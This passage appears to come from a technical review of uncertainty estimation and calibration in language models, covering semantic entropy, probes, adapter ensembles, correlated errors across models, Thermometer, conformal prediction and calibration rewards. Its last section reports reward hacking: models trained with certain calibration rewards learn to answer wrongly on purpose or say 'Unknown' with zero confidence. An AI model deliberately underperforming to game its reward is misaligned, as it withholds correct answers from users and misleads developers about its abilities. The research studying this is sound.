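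| Information available | TriviaQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Llama | MMLU, Qwen | MMLU, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 | 0.803 | 0.773 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| + individual components | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.807 | 0.775 |

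Sampled meanings gave most of the available information, and the rest added at most about 0.04. Each row includes everything above it, so the table does not show how well token probabilities or hidden states would do without the 20 samples. A developer who wants to avoid sampling would need that comparison.

All these classifiers learned from marked answers. Established measures, including semantic entropy and average token entropy, scored no higher than the trained classifier given the corresponding information. Semantic entropy came fairly close, even though it needs no marked answers. Liang and colleagues found that variation in wording among answers with the same meaning was only weakly related to correctness, so semantic entropy loses little by ignoring it.

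On TriviaQA, switching from sampled meanings to hidden states improved results by 0.037 for the post-trained Qwen model and by 0.013 for its base version. Liang and colleagues suggest that post-training may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden state, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Training then requires no answers marked as correct or incorrect, and the trained probe can score an answer without sampling. This resembles distilling an ensemble of belief trackers into one tracker. The probe inherits the mistakes of semantic entropy along with its strengths.

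### Wrong answers that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such consistent errors, which can come from misconceptions learned from the training text or from systematic failures of reasoning. It detects confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change for no good reason. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

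Even when the answers vary, semantic entropy does not show whether the most common one is right. If a model gives the brain myth with probability 0.8 and the fact with probability 0.2, its semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, the same as in the *Frankenstein* example, but here the most common answer is wrong.

Post-training could make repeated errors more common. In the earlier example, an answer was right 70% of the time, and rewarding right answers raised the model's probability of giving it from 0.7 to 1. Semantic entropy would fall from 0.88 bits to zero, but the answer would still be wrong 30% of the time. In practice the effect seems to be incomplete, since the models in the 2024 comparison were post-trained and semantic entropy still found many of their errors.

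In an extreme case, Malinin and Gales gave French and German sentences to a system they had trained to translate English into German. The system often copied the input into the output with high confidence. When they used total uncertainty to tell these sentences from ordinary English ones, the AUROC was 0.19 for French and 0.29 for German, well below the 0.5 of a random guess, because uncertainty was usually lower for the French and German sentences than for the English ones.

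Farquhar and colleagues argue that repeated errors matter less than confabulations. Semantic entropy outperformed methods that can in principle detect both, so they infer that confabulations made up a large share of the errors. But the other methods may have been poor at finding repeated errors, and then the comparison would not show how common those errors were.

Hidden states offer some help in detecting confident errors. Liang and colleagues gradually removed the least confident answers, so the remaining errors were increasingly confident. These errors became harder to detect whichever kind of information was used, but on open-ended questions, hidden states gave their largest advantage among the confident errors. In an example from a much smaller Qwen model, the sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated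 with uncertainty.

### Probes on new topics

A probe learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training examples. If a model answers questions about films well and questions about medieval law poorly, the probe may learn to recognise the subject instead of the error, and it would then be useless on questions about chemistry.

Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse than semantic entropy on questions like those it was trained on, and its performance fell further on a different set of questions. Liang and colleagues report higher figures, but they used newer models, and their classifiers also used sampled answers. Their main experiment does not test transfer to new topics, but their survey concludes from other studies that probes trained on marked answers generalise poorly.

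A hotel company with thousands of marked answers to booking questions could reasonably use a probe for those questions. For a general chatbot, whose users may ask about anything, semantic entropy is safer because it doesn't need marked examples from each subject.

### Questions with several right answers

Semantic entropy can be high even when every answer is correct, as when a model asked to name a city in Germany answers Berlin, Hamburg and Munich in separate samples. "When was the first World Cup?" is harder to interpret because the answer depends on the sport (1930 for men's football, 1975 for men's cricket and 1987 for rugby union). Different answers could reflect different readings of the question or uncertainty about the dates.

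Liang and colleagues try to separate the two by generating clarified versions of the question, such as "When was the first men's football World Cup?", and having the model answer each of them. If the answers within each version agree, the variation came from the question, and the system should ask the user which sport they mean. If they still differ, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer. A dialogue policy makes much the same choice when it either asks which area the user wants a hotel in or searches for one.

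Of the 159 papers in the survey, 146 evaluate whether an uncertainty score predicts correctness, and only three evaluate whether it detects a question that is ambiguous, unanswerable or unlike the training data.

### How benchmarks mark answers

Every AUROC in these comparisons depends on how the researchers decided which answers were right. People can mark a few hundred free-text answers, but researchers use automatic rules for thousands. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, even if other words come in between. The score usually combines the share of the reference's words that are in this sequence with the share of the answer's words that are in it.

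This rule can go wrong in both directions:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 1.00 | Right |
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 | Wrong |
| The capital of France is Paris | The capital of France is Lyon | 0.83 | Right |

The second row is a particular problem for comparing uncertainty scores. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, half of them with one word and half with a six-word sentence. The rule marks all the sentences wrong. Sequence probability also tends to be lower for sentences than for single words. If every sentence had a lower probability than every one-word answer, sequence probability would get a perfect AUROC of 1 for detecting errors, even though the model made none. Semantic entropy would not gain this advantage, so the benchmark would favour the worse method.

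Kuhn and colleagues report that their results held up under other rules for judging correctness, including exact matching. Farquhar and colleagues, who worked with longer answers, checked their automatic marks against human judgements. But Liang and colleagues note, citing 2025 papers by Santilli and colleagues and by Janiak and colleagues, that studies often leave their rule for correctness implicit. Researchers then compare results that rest on different definitions of a right answer. Malinin and Gales scored translations by word overlap, which can give a good translation a low mark because its wording differs from the reference, so the figures of 45.8% and 39.0% may understate how well their measure worked.

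Most of this research also measures only part of what is needed to assess overconfidence. Of the 146 papers that evaluate correctness, 81 report only how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Their results can show that a score helps to find errors, but not whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

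## Ensembles and Bayesian methods at the scale of language models

Repeated sampling from one language model cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. A separately trained model might answer differently, and the disagreement would signal a possible mistake. The fourth premise of the argument for transfer relies on this, but few developers can afford several full language models, and the models they can afford may make the same mistakes.

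### Replacing whole models with adapters

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty estimates. The strongest estimates come from complete networks trained separately, because each can reach a different solution to the same task. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ten such models would take up about 140 gigabytes and need ten times as much training as one.

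Most researchers therefore keep one trained language model fixed and vary only a small addition to it. The usual way to make such an addition is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large tables of weights. LoRA leaves such a table, W, unchanged and learns two narrow tables, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Here r is the rank, the width of the narrow tables, and α is a fixed scaling factor. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Researchers call the added weights an adapter.

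An adapter ensemble consists of several adapters trained for the same task from different random starting points. Developers store the language model only once, but each prediction still takes one pass through the model per adapter.

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained adapter. It measures how steeply the training loss rises as the adapter's weights move away from their final values, and gives each weight a bell curve of plausible values. The curve is wide where the loss hardly changes, because many values would fit the training examples about equally well, and narrow where the loss rises steeply. The system averages its predictions over these curves, which lowers its confidence when the answer depends on weights that the examples only loosely determine.

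Variational methods learn probability distributions over the adapter weights during training. Adapters sampled from these distributions have to fit the labelled examples, while a penalty keeps the distributions close to a broad starting distribution so that they do not shrink to single points. BLoB, a variational method from 2024, treats the adapter weights as independent of one another.

### Results on labelled tasks

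*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variational method with fewer extra parameters. For each of the tables A and B, the method learns a distribution over a much smaller table, 9 by 9 in the main experiments, and generates the adapter weights from that. A small invertible network reshapes the distribution, so it doesn't have to be a bell curve. This adds 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million.

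They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on six sets of questions. Two sets from WinoGrande ask which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence. Two from ARC and one from OpenBookQA cover school science, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table averages their results across the six sets for seven of the nine methods they tested.

| Method | Accuracy, average of six | ECE, average of six | ECE, WinoGrande (small) | ECE, ARC Challenge |
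|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary adapter | 75.9% | 18.0% | 30.8% | 26.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.6% | 17.3% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Checkpoints from one training run | 75.7% | 15.2% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 4.6% |
| Laplace approximation | 76.1% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| BLoB | 77.6% | 5.1% | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 9.2% |

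Bayesian-LoRA was the most accurate method on five of the six sets but had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on only two, and on one of those it beat BLoB by 0.01 percentage points. The paper's headline figure, an 84% reduction in ECE, is relative to the ordinary adapter on the small WinoGrande set. Temperature scaling fits a single number after training, yet it achieved nine-tenths of Bayesian-LoRA's average reduction in ECE and a larger reduction on both ARC sets.

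A control experiment by Lin and colleagues supports the idea that learning a distribution helps. They shrank the distribution almost to a point and removed the reshaping network. On OpenBookQA, this version had an ECE of 9.8%, the same as the ordinary adapter, compared with 5.7% for the full method. Its accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 81.6% for the full method.

Training took about 1.2 times as long as for an ordinary adapter and needed almost no extra memory. Predictions with four samples took 2.8 times as long. By the paper's estimate, an ensemble of three would triple training time, memory use and prediction time. The main comparison does not include such an ensemble's accuracy or calibration, so it does not show how much of an ensemble's benefit remains with methods that need less computation.

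All the methods became less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned adapters on OpenBookQA and then tested them on MMLU questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. Across the four subjects, ECE averaged 15.2% for Bayesian-LoRA, 17.2% for the Laplace approximation, 18.2% for temperature scaling and 35.5% for the ordinary adapter.

In all these tests, the language model chooses from a short list of answers after training on labelled examples. It is therefore a classifier, used under most of the conditions in which the techniques worked on small models. The results show that adapter methods can be applied to a model with 7 billion parameters, but they are little evidence of how well those methods would handle open-ended questions, such as how to plan a trip.

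Lin and colleagues also ran two experiments on longer text. On Wikipedia articles, Bayesian-LoRA lowered the next-token ECE only from 1.48% to 1.41%, because the ordinary adapter was already well calibrated. On competition mathematics, it lowered the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 12.2% to 5.8%, while temperature scaling reached 10.7%. Final-answer accuracy rose from 49.8% to 51.1%. But the mathematics ECE was calculated on the written reasoning, so it may largely reflect how predictable the wording is rather than how likely the final answer is to be right.

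### The uncertainty that disagreement leaves out

Better calibration on labelled tasks does not show that disagreement among ensemble members reveals what a language model has failed to learn. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured this link more directly, using the loss from next-token training.

Some of that loss is irreducible. For example, "My sister's name is" can continue in many ways no matter how much a model has learned. The rest is reducible and arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true probabilities of the next token. For a calibrated model, the reducible loss equals the information in the preceding text that the model fails to use. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat this reducible loss as knowledge uncertainty.

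Base models come close to meeting the calibration condition. None of several corrections applied to the predictions of 45 public base models reduced the loss by as much as 0.34%. But a calibrated model can still predict poorly. For example, a model that ignored the preceding text and always assigned each word a probability equal to its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated.

They then combined the predictions of several models and divided the reducible loss in two:

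spread = average loss of the members − loss of the combined prediction

average reducible loss of a member = spread + reducible loss of the combined prediction

The spread is the part of the knowledge uncertainty that shows up as disagreement between the models, so it is zero when they all agree. It doesn't capture the reducible loss of the combined prediction, which includes the errors that all the models share.

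Their main version of the combined prediction averages the logarithms of the members' probabilities, converts the results back and rescales them to add up to one. The spread at one point in a text then depends only on the predictions, so nobody needs to know which token came next:

spread = −log Σ exp(average of log P(token) over the members), summed over all possible tokens

Suppose there are only two possible next words and the preceding text settles which is right, so the irreducible loss is zero. With two models, the split looks like this:

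| Probability each model gives the right word | Average loss | Visible part | Invisible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

The models in the bottom row make the worse predictions, but comparing them gives no warning.

### How disagreement changes with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 groups of public models, as well as small models they had trained to predict text one character at a time. They tested the public models on web pages collected in August 2026 to limit overlap with the training text. The clearest evidence comes from ensembles whose members had the same design and training text but different random seeds, which set details such as the starting weights. The table gives the visible share of these ensembles' reducible loss.

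| Family | Models per ensemble | Parameters per model | Visible share, smallest size | Visible share, largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 to 10 | 14 million to 405 million | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| DataDecide, trained on web text | 3 | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| DataDecide, trained on mixed text | 3 | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Delphi | 3 | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 9.3% | 14.4% |

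Even at the largest model sizes, more than 85% of the reducible loss was invisible. These figures use the highest irreducible loss that the researchers consider plausible, which maximizes the visible share. Using their lowest value would reduce the visible share for the largest Delphi models from 14.4% to 8.7%.

Disagreement shrinks as models grow, following a power law in the number of parameters N:

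spread ≈ c × N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

The invisible part shrinks faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. By these estimates, making the models ten times larger reduces their disagreement by 17% to 37% and the invisible part by 32% to 53%, so the visible share grows. Extending the fitted curves to a trillion parameters gives central estimates of 13% to 33% for the visible share, but a trillion parameters is about a hundred times the size of the largest Delphi models.

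One likely reason for the slow decline is that models soon agree on easy tokens but keep disagreeing on hard ones. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal mathematical proofs.

Whether the visible share grows with model size depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. If it were zero, the share would shrink with size in every public family the researchers checked. They consider such a low value implausible, and ran a second check that used a stronger model's predictions in place of the true probabilities. The visible share again rose overall in all five families they tested. However, the stronger model may share some of the errors the check is meant to reveal.

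Disagreement was better at showing where knowledge was missing than how much was missing. For the largest models in four public families, it explained 27% to 54% of the variation in estimated reducible loss across positions in the text, while a single model's entropy explained 10% to 27%. For the small character-level models, entropy explained more than disagreement did.

These results concern how well models predict text, not whether their output is true. If a model repeats the brain myth because most texts do, that error is not counted, even in the invisible part. The fitted results also come from base models, so they do not show how post-training changes disagreement.

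An ensemble also uses computing power that could have gone into a larger model. With equal computing power, most ensembles predicted ordinary text less well than one larger model. The fitted laws predict that ensembles will eventually do better as models grow, but the estimated size at which this happens for a pair of DataDecide models is anywhere from 20 billion to 750 billion parameters per model. For Pythia, with the amount of training data held fixed, it is in the trillions or beyond. Below these sizes, a developer who trains an ensemble for its uncertainty estimates would usually have to accept somewhat worse predictions.

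### Models that share most of their training

A cheaper way to build an ensemble is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and let the copies finish training separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on character-level models with up to about 170 million parameters. The copies saw the same remaining text in different orders. The loss of disagreement, relative to models that trained separately from the start, followed another power law:

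share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared training ÷ total training)^0.445

Copies that separate halfway through training therefore lose about 63% of the disagreement. If they share 90% of their training, the formula predicts a loss of 82%, though this is beyond the measured range. For models that share all of their training, it predicts a loss of 86%, but the true loss is 100% because identical models cannot disagree.

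Pairs of adapters on a model that had completed 62.5% of its training disagreed a quarter to a half as much as full copies separated at the same point. By the formula, the full copies keep about 30% of the original disagreement, so the adapters would keep roughly 8% to 15%. The adapters and full copies also used different training settings, so the adapters' small size may not explain the whole difference.

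Developers who build an adapter ensemble normally start from one finished language model, so every member inherits that model's knowledge and mistakes. If the base model repeats the brain myth, nothing in their training on hotel bookings would make ten adapters give different answers about it. They can still interpret a booking request differently, because each adapter learned to do that separately.

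This difference explains how adapter ensembles can work well for classification while missing errors in the base model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Mühlematter and colleagues found good diversity and calibration for adapter ensembles on classification tasks. But Mühlematter and colleagues compared the ensembles with fine-tuned models that also shared a base, not with models trained independently from scratch. Laplace and variational adapters have the same limitation because they also vary only the weights around one fixed language model.

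In a further experiment, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a copy of a model for disagreeing with its parent, but this did not solve the problem. Disagreement between the two models rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, while their average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the increase in disagreement. Their combined predictions were therefore about as good as without the reward.

### Errors shared across companies

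Developers who cannot train their own ensemble can compare models from different companies, which have different designs and probably somewhat different training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent such models are. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

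When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and, where they had the information, shared designs. Replacing older models with more accurate ones may therefore make an ensemble less diverse.

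Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people taking the same test would probably also cluster on it. Some of the shared "errors" may not be errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models got wrong. Sometimes every model chose the same answer, in some cases because the question was flawed. Flawed questions probably make up a larger share of the errors that more accurate models make, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

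*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined probability forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Across 568 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a cited range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data.

A correlation this high leaves little to gain from averaging. If M forecasters have errors of the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, then:

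variance of the average error ÷ variance of one forecaster's error = (1 + (M − 1) × ρ) ÷ M

Averaging across three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15% of the variance, compared with 53% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

Some of the correlation, though, comes from outcomes that no forecaster could predict rather than from shared mistakes. For example, two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads make identical errors, although neither could have done better. Also, the human range comes from earlier research rather than from the same 568 questions.

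### What a second model can still catch

Two models whose errors are strongly correlated can still disagree often enough to be useful for detecting errors. Suppose each model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and both are wrong on 10. If they give the same answer on 60% of these shared errors, as on Helm, flagging the first model's answers where the second disagrees catches 14 of its 20 errors. It also flags 10 correct answers, because the second model gets those questions wrong. The error rate among the 76 unflagged answers is 8%, down from 20% for the first model alone.

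Disagreement between models can also reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) looked at the 5% of answers with the lowest scores on its measure of a model's own uncertainty, and found that other models disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Some earlier methods consulted other models only when the first one was uncertain, so they would have missed these errors. Adding the comparison with other models helped considerably on HotpotQA, a question set on which earlier researchers had found models overconfident.

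*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a faster check. The first model answers once, and a second model reads the answer and computes how probable it finds each token. The resulting score is:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens))

All the probabilities come from the second model. If it gives every token a probability of 0.8, the score is 1.25, and if it gives each 0.1, the score is 10. A high score is a reason to withhold the answer or check it. The method needs no labelled answers and only one pass through the second model. It also works on answers from a commercial chatbot whose token probabilities are hidden.

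The paper argues that a model cannot detect its own confident errors by introspection. This claim is probably too strong, since Liang and colleagues found that hidden states gave their largest advantage among confident errors on open-ended questions. But reading hidden states requires access to the first model's internals, while a second model needs only the text.

Perplexity still depends on wording as well as meaning. The second model may give a low probability to a correct answer because it is phrased unusually, and a high probability to a familiar myth. Having both models answer several times and comparing the meanings of their answers addresses the phrasing problem, but takes more computation. It would still miss a myth that both models learned from the same kind of text.

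## Correcting confidence with labels, rewards or the model's own confidence

Most methods for correcting a classifier's confidence compare it with answers that people have marked. The fifth premise of the argument for transfer is that developers can correct a language model's confidence without marking answers for every task. Experiments support a limited version of this. Marked answers from some tasks improve calibration on others, though usually by less than on the original tasks. Methods that use no marked answers have had less consistent results.

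### One temperature for many tasks

Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature, and a temperature fitted to one task may not suit another. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions on two subjects, always with 90% confidence, and gets 85% right in the first and 70% in the second. Lowering its confidence to match its accuracy would take a temperature of 1.27 for the first subject and 2.59 for the second.

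*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to predict a suitable temperature for a task from its questions alone. The language model processes each question, and the small network turns the resulting hidden state into a temperature. Thermometer averages these temperatures over all available questions from the task, then divides the language model's scores by the average.

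The small network learns from labelled questions on many other tasks. Training adjusts it to predict temperatures that give the right answers a high probability, with a mild penalty for temperatures far from 1. On a new task it needs only unlabelled questions. It adds about 0.5% to the running time and never changes which answer is most probable.

They tested Thermometer with Llama 2 Chat (7B) on the 57 subjects of MMLU, each time training Thermometer on 56 subjects and testing it on the remaining one. They also trained it on six sets of free-text questions and tested it on six others. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE).

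| Correction | Uses labels from the tested task | ECE, MMLU | ECE, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 26.0% | 12.7% |
| One temperature fitted on the other tasks | No | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| Thermometer | No | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Temperature fitted on the tested task | Yes | 6.2% | 2.9% |

On MMLU, Thermometer achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement that labels from the tested subject would have given, and it reduced the error in every subject. On free text it achieved about two-thirds of that improvement and did only slightly better than a single shared temperature. MMLU's subjects all use four-option exam questions, which probably makes it easier to transfer a correction between them. With Llama 2, Thermometer did about as well as a shared temperature on 23 more varied tasks from the BIG-bench collection. With another model, FLAN-T5-XL, it did better than a shared temperature on 20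 of the 23.

For free text, the researchers had the model answer, then asked it whether its answer was correct. This turns the problem back into a classification with two labels, and Thermometer corrects the probability of "Yes". The training labels depend on how closely each answer resembles a reference answer, measured for example by ROUGE-L. If that rule marks a correct answer as wrong because of its wording, Thermometer trains on a wrong label.

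Thermometer's error fell sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that. A network trained with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also improved the calibration of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, so developers could train it on a small model and use it on a larger one. But Thermometer beat ordinary temperature scaling only when there were fewer than about thirty labelled examples from the new task.

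Thermometer also assumes that questions arrive sorted by task, but a chatbot might receive a tax question followed by a request for a recipe. Predicting a separate temperature for each question would suit a chatbot better, but Shen and colleagues found it slightly less effective than averaging the temperatures over a task.

One older technique failed completely in the same experiments. Monte Carlo dropout produced no variation at all in the predictions of Llama 2 Chat.

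### Widening intervals with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses labelled data, but it gives a range or a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, applied it to Fermi questions, which call for an estimate to the nearest power of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Their test, FermiEval, has 1,000 such questions from a school science competition. They asked small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for intervals that should contain the right answer 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% of the time.

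The 99% intervals contained the right answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the target was 90%, 59% when it was 95% and 64% when it was 99%.

The correction, known as split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. The model gives an interval, from L to U, for each of n questions whose answers are known.
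2. A score measures how far each right answer y lies outside its interval:

   score = max(L − y, y − U)

   The score is negative if the answer lies inside.
3. The scores are put in order from lowest to highest, and the correction is the score in position k:

   k = target probability × (n + 1), rounded up

4. Every new interval is extended by this correction at both ends.

Suppose the model gives an interval of 10 to 12 for the exponent of the number of pennies. The right exponent is 13, which is 1 above the interval, so the score is 1. With 500 marked questions and a target of 99%, k is 496. If the 496th score is 6, the interval widens by 6 at each end and becomes 4 to 18.

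This works even if the model's intervals are poor. If a new question comes from the same source as the marked ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 501 scores. It therefore has at least a 496 in 501 chance, or just over 99%, of being no higher than the 496th marked score.

After the correction, all three models came close to their targets. Epstein and colleagues also scored intervals by adding their width to a penalty for missing the answer, so that a model could not do well just by giving very wide intervals. The correction reduced this score by 25% at the 90% target and by 59% at the 99% target.

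However, the guarantee covers only the average over all questions, so the intervals could contain every answer in physics and miss many in biology. It also fails if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the marked set. A 99% target needs at least 99 marked questions, because with fewer, k is larger than n. The correction also widens every interval by the same amount, so it makes good estimates vaguer and doesn't help a user tell them from bad ones.

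Token probabilities offered another way to improve the intervals. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with only the exponent, then collected the most probable exponents until their probabilities added up to the target. These ranges contained the right answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. The model's token probabilities therefore contained much of the uncertainty missing from its stated intervals, at least when the answer was a single number. At the 90% target, however, the ranges scored worse overall than the stated intervals because they were wider.

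### Rewarding accurate confidence

Thermometer and conformal prediction leave the language model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning can instead train the model to state its confidence accurately. Because rewarding only right answers tends to make models overconfident, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, include the stated confidence in the reward:

reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

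Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

Suppose a model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average reward depends on the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
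|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Stating the true probability earns the most. If the chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is q, the average reward simplifies to:

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second part disappears when q equals p, which leaves p². This is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also encourages the model to choose its best answer. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average reward of only 0.09, even if the model correctly stated its confidence as 30%.

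Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then analysed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA and on six question sets not used in training, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

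| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46% | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 7% | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24% | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21% | 0.68 |

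RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with hardly any loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, which temperature scaling can't do on yes-or-no questions. When the model was trained only for right answers, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

About half of the base model's calibration error remained on the unfamiliar sets. The ECE of 21% is still high, at seven times the error on HotpotQA. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an ECE of 10% on mathematics and 25% on other subjects, down from 45% for the base model. First training the model briefly on 500 written analyses of uncertainty lowered the ECE on other subjects from 25% to 18%, but it also lowered accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%.

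In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from writing about uncertainty. When they prompted the model trained only for correct answers to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 37% to 34%. The RLCR model's ECE rose from 3% to 9% when they told it to skip the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

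The RLCR model was also more consistent when it answered the same question several times. On HotpotQA, its confidence in conflicting answers added up to about 100%, as it should, but the totals were often higher on unfamiliar questions.

### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use a logarithmic reward that punishes confident errors much more severely:

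reward = log(stated confidence) if the answer is right

reward = log(1 − stated confidence) if it is wrong

A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a logarithmic reward of −4.6, whereas the reward in RLCR never falls below −1. The average logarithmic reward for a given answer is also highest when the model states its true chance of being right.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8B) on trivia questions and had it state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Before training, its stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 34.6%. They report that their method substantially improved calibration, including on tasks the model had not trained on. Measuring agreement between repeated answers gave an error of 11.3% without training, but it requires answering each question several times.

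Their method fixes the answer first and rewards only the confidence stated afterwards. This separation is necessary because the logarithmic reward would otherwise encourage the model to give wrong answers on purpose. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% confidence earns −0.61 on average. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence close to zero earns almost 0, a higher reward.

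Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn this trick. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on its answers and confidence together, using only the logarithmic reward or only the Brier score, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four question sets.

Adding a point for each right answer doesn't always solve the problem. With the logarithmic reward, a model still gets a higher expected reward by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. If the squared penalty in RLCR is doubled, the threshold is 50%. The table shows the resulting accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on DeepMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

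| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| One point for a right answer, plus the logarithmic reward | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| RLCR with the squared penalty doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. It gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong, sometimes by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On another set of mathematics problems, the same reward caused almost no loss of accuracy, so a developer who tested on only one set could miss the fault.

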